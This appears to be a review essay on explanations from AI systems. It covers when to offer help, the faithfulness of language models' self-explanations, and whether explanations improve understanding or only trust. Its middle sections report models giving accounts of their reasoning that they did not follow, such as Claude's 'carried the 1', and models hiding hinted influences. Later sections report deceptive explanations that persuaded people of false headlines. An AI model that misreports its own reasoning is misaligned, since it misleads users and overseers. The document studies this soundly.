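Liu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 41% correct during calibration to 62%. But calibration came first for everyone, so practice and the help itself may account for part of that rise. The benefit of better timing is closer to 7 to 11 percentage points. Some of that benefit may come from more help rather than better timing, since participants accepted about three more explanations when the threshold followed the rules. The study also did not test a help button that users could press whenever they liked.

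The system was wrong about the need for help 39% of the time and was still useful, perhaps because declining an offer took little effort. A similar system would be harder to build for the kitchen robot because the robot cannot check whether its owner has understood, whereas a quiz program can check whether an answer is right and adjust its threshold accordingly.

### When to interrupt

Suppose that explaining something to a confused user has a benefit B, and interrupting a user who isn't confused has a cost C. If the probability of confusion is p, speaking is worthwhile on average when

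p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

An alarm from a detector raises p, but often by less than people expect. Suppose a user is confused in 5% of moments, and a detector catches 80% of these but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the rest. In 1,000 moments, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not confused | 95 | 855 | 950 |
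| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are right. If B is 3 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%, so the system should speak at each alarm. Over the 1,000 moments, it gains 40 × 3 = 120 and loses 95 × 1 = 95. If C is 2, the threshold rises to 2/5, or 40%, and the system should stay silent, because speaking at every alarm would still gain 120 but lose 190.

Because confusion is rare in this example, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every case. If the detector caught all 50 cases without reducing false alarms, only 34% of its alarms would be right. If it still caught 80% of cases but raised half as many false alarms, 46% would be right, which is enough even when C is 2. At the rates Gemini achieved on the two-second clips, only about 14% would be right.

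The system can also use information about the situation. If the robot has just done something its owner probably didn't expect, the probability that she is confused might be 20% before the robot observes her. An alarm from the detector in the example would raise that probability to 67%.

B and C differ between tasks and can change within one. Liu and colleagues argue that when questions follow one another, overlooking a confused user may do more harm than making an unnecessary offer, because one difficulty can affect later answers. For a learner who is still making progress, B may be close to zero or even negative, since an explanation would take away her chance to work out the answer. B increases once she is stuck. A tutor might therefore ignore a frown after ten seconds but respond to the same frown after two minutes. Designers will have to estimate both values, for example from how often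 users dismiss an explanation.

### Offering an explanation first

Instead of choosing between explaining and staying silent, the system can often ask "Would you like to know why I'm doing this?" This question disturbs a user who isn't confused less than a full explanation would, but some confused users will decline. Suppose it lowers C, the harm of speaking to a user who isn't confused, from 2 to 0.5. Suppose also that two-thirds of confused users accept, which lowers B, the benefit of speaking to a confused user, from 3 to 2. The threshold for speaking, C/(B + C), then falls from 40% to 20%. An alarm that is right 30% of the time would therefore justify offering an explanation but not giving one unasked.

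Thirty of Liu and colleagues' 32 participants did not find the offers disruptive. Most said that whether they accepted depended on how confident they were, so people who are confidently wrong will decline the offers. D'Mello and Graesser also found learners reluctant to admit that they were confused, which is another reason to explain serious decisions, such as loan refusals, without asking first.

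Janssens and colleagues suggest that robots ask for feedback where they need it. A kitchen robot could ask, "Did you expect me to start with the cups?" Asking requires no camera, and the answer may reveal more than the user's face would.

Users should also be able to decide how readily the system offers unprompted help. Liu and colleagues propose letting users switch between three settings during a task: the system helps automatically, signals that help is available, or waits for a request. In their study, 22 participants valued the unprompted offers, while three wanted more control. A sensible default is important because many users will never change it. The smartwatch users Wang and colleagues interviewed often disliked the extra effort that control required.

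Frequent help can also make people passive. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants waited for the pop-up and became frustrated when it didn't come. To avoid this, a tutor could start with a hint and explain more only if the learner remains stuck.

### The privacy cost of watching

C applies only when the system interrupts someone, but monitoring affects people all the time. In the example, the detector has to watch all 1,000 moments to help in 40 of them. A camera in a kitchen would also record children and visitors who never agreed to it.

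Some ways of detecting confusion reveal more about the user than others. A program can count repeated errors without recording anything outside its own window, but a camera captures faces and rooms, and skin sensors measure bodily reactions that people can't easily control. It makes sense to use the least intrusive method that works, process the data on the device and delete it soon afterwards.

People other than the user may also see records of confusion. Dong and colleagues propose reports that show education experts when a student was confused, so that the experts can decide whether to step in. This could help a struggling student, but she might also worry that the reports will affect her grade. A lender that records where applicants hesitate over a form could use the information to judge them instead of improving its explanations.

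*Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the privacy precautions researchers took when running a coffee-making robot in a university hallway. Tape on the floor marked the recording area, and signs explained what the system recorded. The researchers kept recordings only of people who gave written consent, and the camera that detected approaching people stored no video. People could stay out of the area, which is harder for someone who lives with a robot.

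### Outside the laboratory

The hallway study is also the closest of these to a test in everyday life. The robot served coffee for about three weeks without a researcher present, and 49 people used it, alone or in groups of up to seven. Some of its mistakes were planned, such as failing to put a cup under the machine, and others were accidental.

People reacted to the errors in many ways, but they also reacted to each other, their phones and passers-by. They laughed at 35% of the errors, and in 33% of the interactions they laughed when there was no error. They spoke to the robot in response to only 14% of the errors. Groups gave more signs than single users, both useful and irrelevant.

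Stiber and colleagues analysed these reactions afterwards from the recordings. The robot did not try to interpret them at the time or explain its errors, so the study doesn't show whether a robot could have picked the right moment to speak.

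## Can an explanation in human terms be true of a system that does not reason like a human?

An explanation can be well timed and plainly worded and still be false. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers asked it for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got that answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

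Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. It worked along two paths at once:

- One path estimated the total. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 makes something near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5.

The model then combined the two results. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

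The mismatch probably comes from training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without any such guide. Training did not force its explanations to match its method. Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, rather like turning the hands of a clock.

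### How the researchers could tell

A single neuron in a language model usually serves several unrelated functions, so looking at neurons one by one reveals little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. It has 30 million "features", many of which stand for something a person can name, such as "ends in 6". To find the features used in addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and noted which sums activated each feature. For 36 + 59, they then traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They repeated the tracing for the conversation in which the model went on to explain itself, and found that the same features were active.

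Because the substitute is imperfect, such a trace is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers changed features in the real model and watched the output. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where it had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998 instead.

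That result confirms that the feature sets the last digit, but a system that carries would have made the same mistake. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "6 plus 0" in the sum 36 + 59 would distinguish the two methods. A system that carries would write down 6, carry nothing and reach 86, while a system that combines the last digit with a rough total near 92 should reach 96.

Tracing can also show that an explanation is faithful. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found features for the step it described, taking the square root of 64. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that tracing found no evidence of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint.

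Few explanations will ever be checked this way. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the trace for a text of a few dozen words. Most tests of faithfulness therefore rely on the model's outward behaviour.

### Changing an input

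One test is to change a detail of the input. If the answer changes, the detail mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, then repeated them with a cue that pointed to a particular answer. One cue was the statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was, for example, B. Whenever a model switched to the suggested answer, Chua and Evans used a second model to check whether the written reasoning described the cue as an influence on the answer. Repeating the cue did not count.

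The study compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of switched answers for which the model reported the influence.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
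| A black square beside the suggested answer, as in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for the suggested answer | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| The suggested answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The reasoning models did much better, but they still left out most of the influences. The worst result came from the most ordinary cue, a user replying "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Every model that changed its answer after this reply almost always failed to say that the user's doubt was the reason.

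Chua and Evans suspect that training is part of the cause. Developers have often trained ordinary models with a second model that scores the entire response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the scoring model, and it gave higher scores to responses that hid the cue. This evidence is indirect because they did not have the scoring models that developers use. But a scoring model without information about the switch would plausibly score a confident argument higher than an admission that a professor's opinion decided the answer.

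The results vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, the least faithful model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time, and the most faithful did so 89.9% of the time.

Planted hints are artificial, but models also give misleading reasons without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 leading models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 attempts, in one case arguing correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it again said no in 126 of 200 attempts, although the correct answer is yes. This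 time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fitted a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%. A similar pattern could arise without any made-up reasons if the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. However, the researchers found signs of the bias inside a model before it had begun to reason. Either way, a user who asks only one of the two questions sees a sensible argument and has no reason to doubt it.

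### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that such tests only look for failures. As models improve, fewer of them are swayed by a hint or contradict themselves, so the tests become less informative. The paper proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer then has to guess what the model will predict for a second patient who differs in one or two details. If the explanation correctly describes what the model looks at, the observer should guess better after reading it. The measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

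gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer guesses 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 86 with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Explanations helped the observers predict the behavior of all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was highest for diabetes predictions (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

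Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle sounds reasonable, but it can't have decided both cases.

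The study also tested whether models' explanations contain information about themselves that outsiders don't have. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, for example using Claude 4.5's explanation in place of GPT-5's. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. This suggests that models have some self-knowledge, but that a well-informed outsider's explanations could provide most of the benefit.

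This result is more encouraging than the tests with hints suggest, though even a gain of 37% leaves most of the observers' errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a perfect observer could have reached only 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. The choice of test also matters. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that different measures of faithfulness can give substantially different results for the same explanations.

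### Training for faithful explanations

If training is part of the problem, different training might help. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) first measured which word in a text mattered most to a model's answer by blanking out each word in turn and recording how far the model's confidence in that answer fell. Suppose a model is 95% sure that "I hate waking up early" is negative. If its confidence falls to 40% without "hate" but only to 93% without "early", "hate" is the most influential word.

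The researchers then trained two models on 50,000 explanations based on such measurements. They counted an explanation as faithful if changing the text in line with it changed the model's answer. These are the results for the larger model when it judged whether short texts were positive or negative:

| What the model had to do | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
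| Blank out the most important word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change one word to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three styles of explanation. Training in one style also improved explanations in the others. For example, a model that had learned to name the important word became better at rewriting the text to reverse its answer.

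The scores are still low, partly because the test is strict. A text with several angry words stays negative when one of them is removed, even if the model correctly identified the most important one. The models were also small and already old. A more basic limit is that this training teaches a model which parts of the input matter, but not how it combines them. It would not have corrected Claude's account of 36 + 59, since Claude could already identify both numbers as important.

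### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

We accept people's reasons even though they can't observe their own brains. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) therefore argues that many demands for transparent AI set a double standard. Human decision-makers are often wrong about their motives and make up reasons afterwards. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant over a scruffy one without mentioning clothes.

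Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but disagree that it should describe a system's inner workings. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her decision better than any list of brain states. They want automated decisions explained at the same level, that of Dennett's intentional stance. For example, a driver could be told how much each factor counted, or that she would have got the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. They think the amount of transparency required should depend on what is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides.

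Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* divides the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise is easy to doubt, because if loan officers' decisions are as opaque as a program's, we could ask for more transparency from both.

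*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends the double standard. Its main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 Max reported the wrong angle, and a control program pushed the aircraft's nose down. In ordinary terms, the program "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That description omits the important fact that the designers had let the program rely on a single sensor. Many different designs could have led to the same false "belief", and preventing another crash requires knowing which design did.

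Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour also sometimes needs this kind of explanation, for instance when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But engineers can inspect and change a program far more easily than a brain. People also bear more responsibility for what programs do, because they choose how to build them.

Their other argument is about systems whose workings can't be translated into ordinary terms. A network that detects dogs in pictures might rely on a complicated formula combining the colours of several pixels. No belief about dogs corresponds to that formula. An explanation in everyday words would only approximate it, and nobody could check whether the explanation was faithful.

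The two sides partly have different listeners in mind. Air-crash investigators need to know about the sensor, so the IEEE standard has a separate transparency scale for them. The sentence about driving at night is more useful to a driver who wants cheaper insurance. But that sentence has to be true, and for a neural network, someone may have to test or inspect the system to find out whether it is.

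### Goals, steps and the sum

Dennett's theory suggests how an explanation in human terms could be true of a machine. As Günther and Kasirzadeh stress, the theory allows us to say that a system believes something only if this helps us predict what the system will do. The system does not have to resemble a human inside. "It was adding the two numbers" passes this test for Claude, and is true however the model adds, because it lets us predict that Claude will answer 96 if someone changes 36 + 59 to 36 + 60.

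"I carried the 1" is a claim about the steps the model took, so it needs more evidence. Predicting the model's answers to other two-digit sums would not expose the error, because an observer would expect correct answers with or without the explanation. Testing the model on longer numbers might expose it. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but combining a rough total with the last digit works only if the rough total is within 5 of the right answer. A user who believed the explanation could therefore trust the model with sums that its real method can't handle.

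Zerilli and colleagues could point out that people do the same thing. Someone who sees at once that the answer is 95 may still write out the carrying when a teacher asks for the working. That working is a good justification because it shows that 95 is correct. But the model was asked how it got the answer, and a person who claimed to have carried the 1 without doing so would also be wrong. Holding people and machines to the same standard therefore doesn't make the model's explanation true.

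The example supports Günther and Kasirzadeh in that only an inspection of the model revealed the mistake. But it also gives a reason for optimism about opaque networks, because this part of the network could be translated into human terms. The model could have said, "I estimated that the total was about 92 and worked out separately that it had to end in 5." Any lay user could follow that. The model's actual answer failed because it described a method the model had not used, not because it was in human terms. Some other computations, like the formula in the dog detector, may have no such translation.

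### What a designer can do

A designer can start by tying each sentence to a measured cause. Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans, and the model refuses an applicant with a missed payment. The lender runs the application 20 times, and the model accepts it 4 times. Without the missed payment, it accepts 17 times. With £5,000 more income, it accepts 6 times. The lender's letter could then say:

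| Sentence | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "Your missed payment counted heavily against you." | Acceptances rose from 4 to 17 out of 20 without it |
| "Earning £5,000 more would probably not have changed the result." | Acceptances rose only from 4 to 6 |
| "We have not tested whether your address or job made a difference." | The list of details that the lender left unchanged |
| "We take missed payments into account because customers who have missed one repay less reliably." | The lender's own records, which justify the policy but don't show how the model reached this decision |

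The measurements need some care. If the applicant has missed two payments and either would be enough for a refusal, removing them one at a time wouldn't change the decision, and the lender could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing both together would reveal their effect. The applicant learns from the third sentence what the explanation leaves out, so she doesn't assume the letter covers everything.

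The letter should also mark the last sentence as a justification, for example by starting it with "Our policy is". Justifications have their own value, especially when a public authority makes the decision. An article on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, argues for keeping the existing human standard of explanation when AI supports such decisions. The authority then remains fully responsible, and people can question it in ordinary language. But a justification can be sound even if it played no part in the decision, like the reason Oliver's caseworker gave for refusing him sickness benefit. If an applicant mistakes a justification for an account of how the decision was made, she may not look for the real cause.

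Claude's answer about the sum would have been accurate if it had made the same distinction. "You can check this by adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens" is true and useful to someone who doubts the result. A model without reliable information about its own method can offer a check like this and say that it doesn't know how it arrived at the answer.

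## Do people understand more after an explanation, or only trust more?

A faithful explanation can still leave its reader with a false picture of the system. Researchers will miss this if they only ask people whether the explanation was good. Studies measure several outcomes, and a result for one often doesn't hold for the others:

| Outcome | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A rating of the explanation |
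| Felt understanding | Agreement with a statement such as "I understand how the system decides" |
| Tested understanding | Whether the person can predict what the system will do in a new case |
| Trust | Agreement with a statement such as "I can rely on this system" |
| Reliance | Whether the person follows the system's advice |

Measuring reliance takes two figures, how often people follow right advice and how often they resist wrong advice. Suppose a bank clerk judges ten loan applications alone, then sees a program's advice and may change her answers. In four cases, her first answer was wrong and the program's is right. She switches in three of them, so she follows right advice 75% of the time. In two cases, she was right and the program is wrong. She keeps her answer in one, so she resists wrong advice 50% of the time. In the other four cases, both were right. Her score rises from six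 to eight, but the total doesn't show that she gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice.

Someone like CK receives a decision, not advice, so for her the equivalent of overreliance is accepting a wrong refusal because the explanation sounds convincing.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate how well they understand even everyday objects. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question about the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reports that participants' ratings fell after they tried to explain the objects. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory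 depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not a lesson on radio waves. A listener who knows what kind of songs a music app recommends might likewise feel that she knows how it chooses them.

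According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics.

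### Empty explanations

An explanation may also persuade people simply because it has the form of one. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked 120 people at a library's photocopier to let someone else go first. When the person asking had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier.

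*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten received no explanations, and ten received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

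| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the app processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups are tiny, and all the participants had a background in IT. The salad result is also ambiguous, because the empty explanation promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and some participants said they chose the salad for that reason. The answers about understanding are harder to dismiss, since the empty explanations contained nothing about the data processing for participants to understand.

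Bad explanations don't always persuade people. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. The AI's explanations were plausible but unfaithful, and people who received them were less likely to follow the AI. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, perhaps because many people have firm opinions about pop songs. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, even though they could see how often it was right.

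### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chatbot

The largest test here of explanations as an aid to decisions comes from He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. Their 306 participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven details such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the ten. There were five groups of 61 or 62 people:

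- **No explanation:** participants saw only the advice.
- **Dashboard:** they could also open five kinds of explanation on separate tabs, including feature attributions and counterfactual explanations.
- **Chatbot with buttons:** they got the same explanations by choosing from set questions.
- **Chatbot with comparisons:** this version also related the explanations to the three details that the participant had considered most important.
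- **Language-model chatbot:** GPT-4 answered questions in the participant's own words, using the same five kinds of explanation.

| Group | Final answer agreed with the AI | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
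| Chatbot with comparisons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation significantly increased agreement with the AI and made people significantly worse at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. People who used the language-model chatbot were also significantly worse at this than people who used the dashboard. Only the chatbot with buttons significantly increased the use of correct advice. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

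Anyone who had accepted all the AI's advice would have scored 70%, more than the average of any group, so following it was a reasonable policy. But an explanation should help people recognise when the advice is wrong, and these explanations made this harder.

According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The body of the paper calls these improvements limited, and the statistical tests don't support them. How well participants felt they understood the AI did not differ significantly between the interfaces. To test understanding, He and colleagues compared the three details that each participant named as most important with the model's feature attributions. Participants who used the language-model interface did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations, although they had asked for feature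 attributions more often than the groups with the simpler chatbots. Participants who used the dashboard or either of the simpler chatbots found the AI more understandable and predictable than those who got no explanations, but two other measures of trust did not differ significantly.

The figures for wrong advice are rough because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations. Because He and colleagues added the language-model group later, as a follow-up, its members may have differed from those in the other groups.

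In the same study, people who felt more strongly that the explanations they received had helped them understand the important details were no more accurate (a correlation of 0.05) and were worse at resisting wrong advice (−0.29). Those who could name the important details were more accurate (0.33) but also worse at resisting wrong advice (−0.30), perhaps because people who weigh the details as the model does will also make its mistakes. The illusion of explanatory depth may have caused the overreliance, as He and colleagues suspect, but they did not measure it directly.

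### Answers that the explanation did not contain

People can feel that they understand an explanation because they fill its gaps without noticing. *Explanation Navigator* studied how this happens by interviewing nine people with no formal training in machine learning. They saw three explanations of the score of 31 that a neural network gave Alex, an applicant for a higher credit card limit. For each explanation, they had to say which details had mattered most, whether a certain detail had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and how Alex could reach a score of 50. None of the explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions.

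| Explanation | What it showed | What people wrongly read into it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each detail had raised or lowered Alex's score | Four people thought it also showed what would happen if a detail changed |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest changes that would give Alex a higher score | Seven thought that the details in it had mattered most to the score of 31 |
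| Curves | How Alex's score would change if a single detail changed | All nine judged from the curves which details had mattered most, and all assumed that the curves applied to other applicants |

The last inference is wrong because the steepest curve shows which change would have the largest effect on a score, not which detail made the score what it is. The lender that takes off 3 points for each missed payment and adds 1 for each year at an address has a steeper curve for missed payments. But suppose an applicant has no missed payments, like the typical customer, and moved house recently. Her score differs from the typical customer's because of her short stay at her address.

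Participants mostly read correctly what an explanation showed. When a question went beyond that, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from it, apparently without realising they had assumed anything. They rarely answered that they couldn't tell.

More explanations did not reliably help. The researchers next showed all three on one dashboard, which contained every answer. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant had used the curves to judge which details mattered most. When the feature attribution seemed to agree, the participant took this as proof that curves show importance.

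A chatbot then answered each of the participants' questions with a suitable explanation, as many conversational explainers do. It gave correct information but didn't point out why the first explanation couldn't answer the question. One participant read the correct feature attribution and still preferred the curves for judging importance.

### A guide to what an explanation cannot show

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that corrects the misreading first. It works out what the user wants to know, then uses a prepared description of each type of explanation and its limits to check whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If that explanation can't, the chatbot tells the user why and then shows one that can.

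They tested it with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves. A third of each group saw only the explanation, with a short note on what it showed. Another third used a reduced version of the guide, which stated the explanation's limits but offered no second explanation. The rest used the full guide. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot's help. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

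| | Explanation only | Limits stated | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: recognised what it couldn't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Feature attribution: all ten questions correct | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves: recognised what they couldn't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Curves: all ten questions correct | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

The figures for all ten questions are average shares of correct answers. The full guide more than doubled how often people recognized unanswerable questions for feature attributions, and nearly quadrupled it for curves. It also improved their answers to the four answerable questions by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation, so people had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" to everything.

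Some of the gain may come from practice. People with the full guide spent about 16 minutes on the study, while those who saw only the explanation spent 10, and the guide's prepared descriptions included mistakes from the interviews that were later covered in the test. The large study had no group that used the ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that the ordinary chatbot fails comes from nine people.

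Participants did not notice how much they had gained. The full guide raised test scores by 27 and 32 points, but ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not change significantly. People who learned only about the limits of a feature attribution rated it as less detailed than people who saw it without that warning did. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would have a reason to leave such warnings out.

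### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A system can also make a good case for something false. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half the labels were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the labels, while the other also saw explanations by GPT-3, an early language model.

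The AI's wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. These explanations argued about the headline and did not describe how the AI had reached its label, but a reader could easily think they did both.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how far ratings could move in each direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

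*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier account of the same experiment. It includes another group that judged trivia, for a total of 1,192 people. At least one trivia item looks mislabelled. The paper labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This doesn't affect the results for headlines.

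People who did better on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less effective at persuading people that a false headline was true when they were logically invalid, but the effect for true headlines was not significant. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true without the conclusion being true, as when someone argues that a news channel must be planning to expand because it supports a popular politician. Today's language models write far better arguments than GPT-3, so readers probably can't count on finding such flaws.

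### What overreliance looks like

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for signs of overreliance while people were working. The researchers recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a language model for three tasks: ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They planted errors in the model's answers and told it to defend them. They measured overreliance mainly by how much these errors affected the work participants handed in.

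People with low overreliance often read the task carefully before turning to the model, and edited text after pasting it. When ranking items, they read the model's answer and then worked through the list alone. People with high overreliance went back to the model for each item, and when planning the trip they pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs. Pasting is linked to overreliance partly because of how overreliance was measured, since anyone who copies more of a text with errors will hand in more errors.

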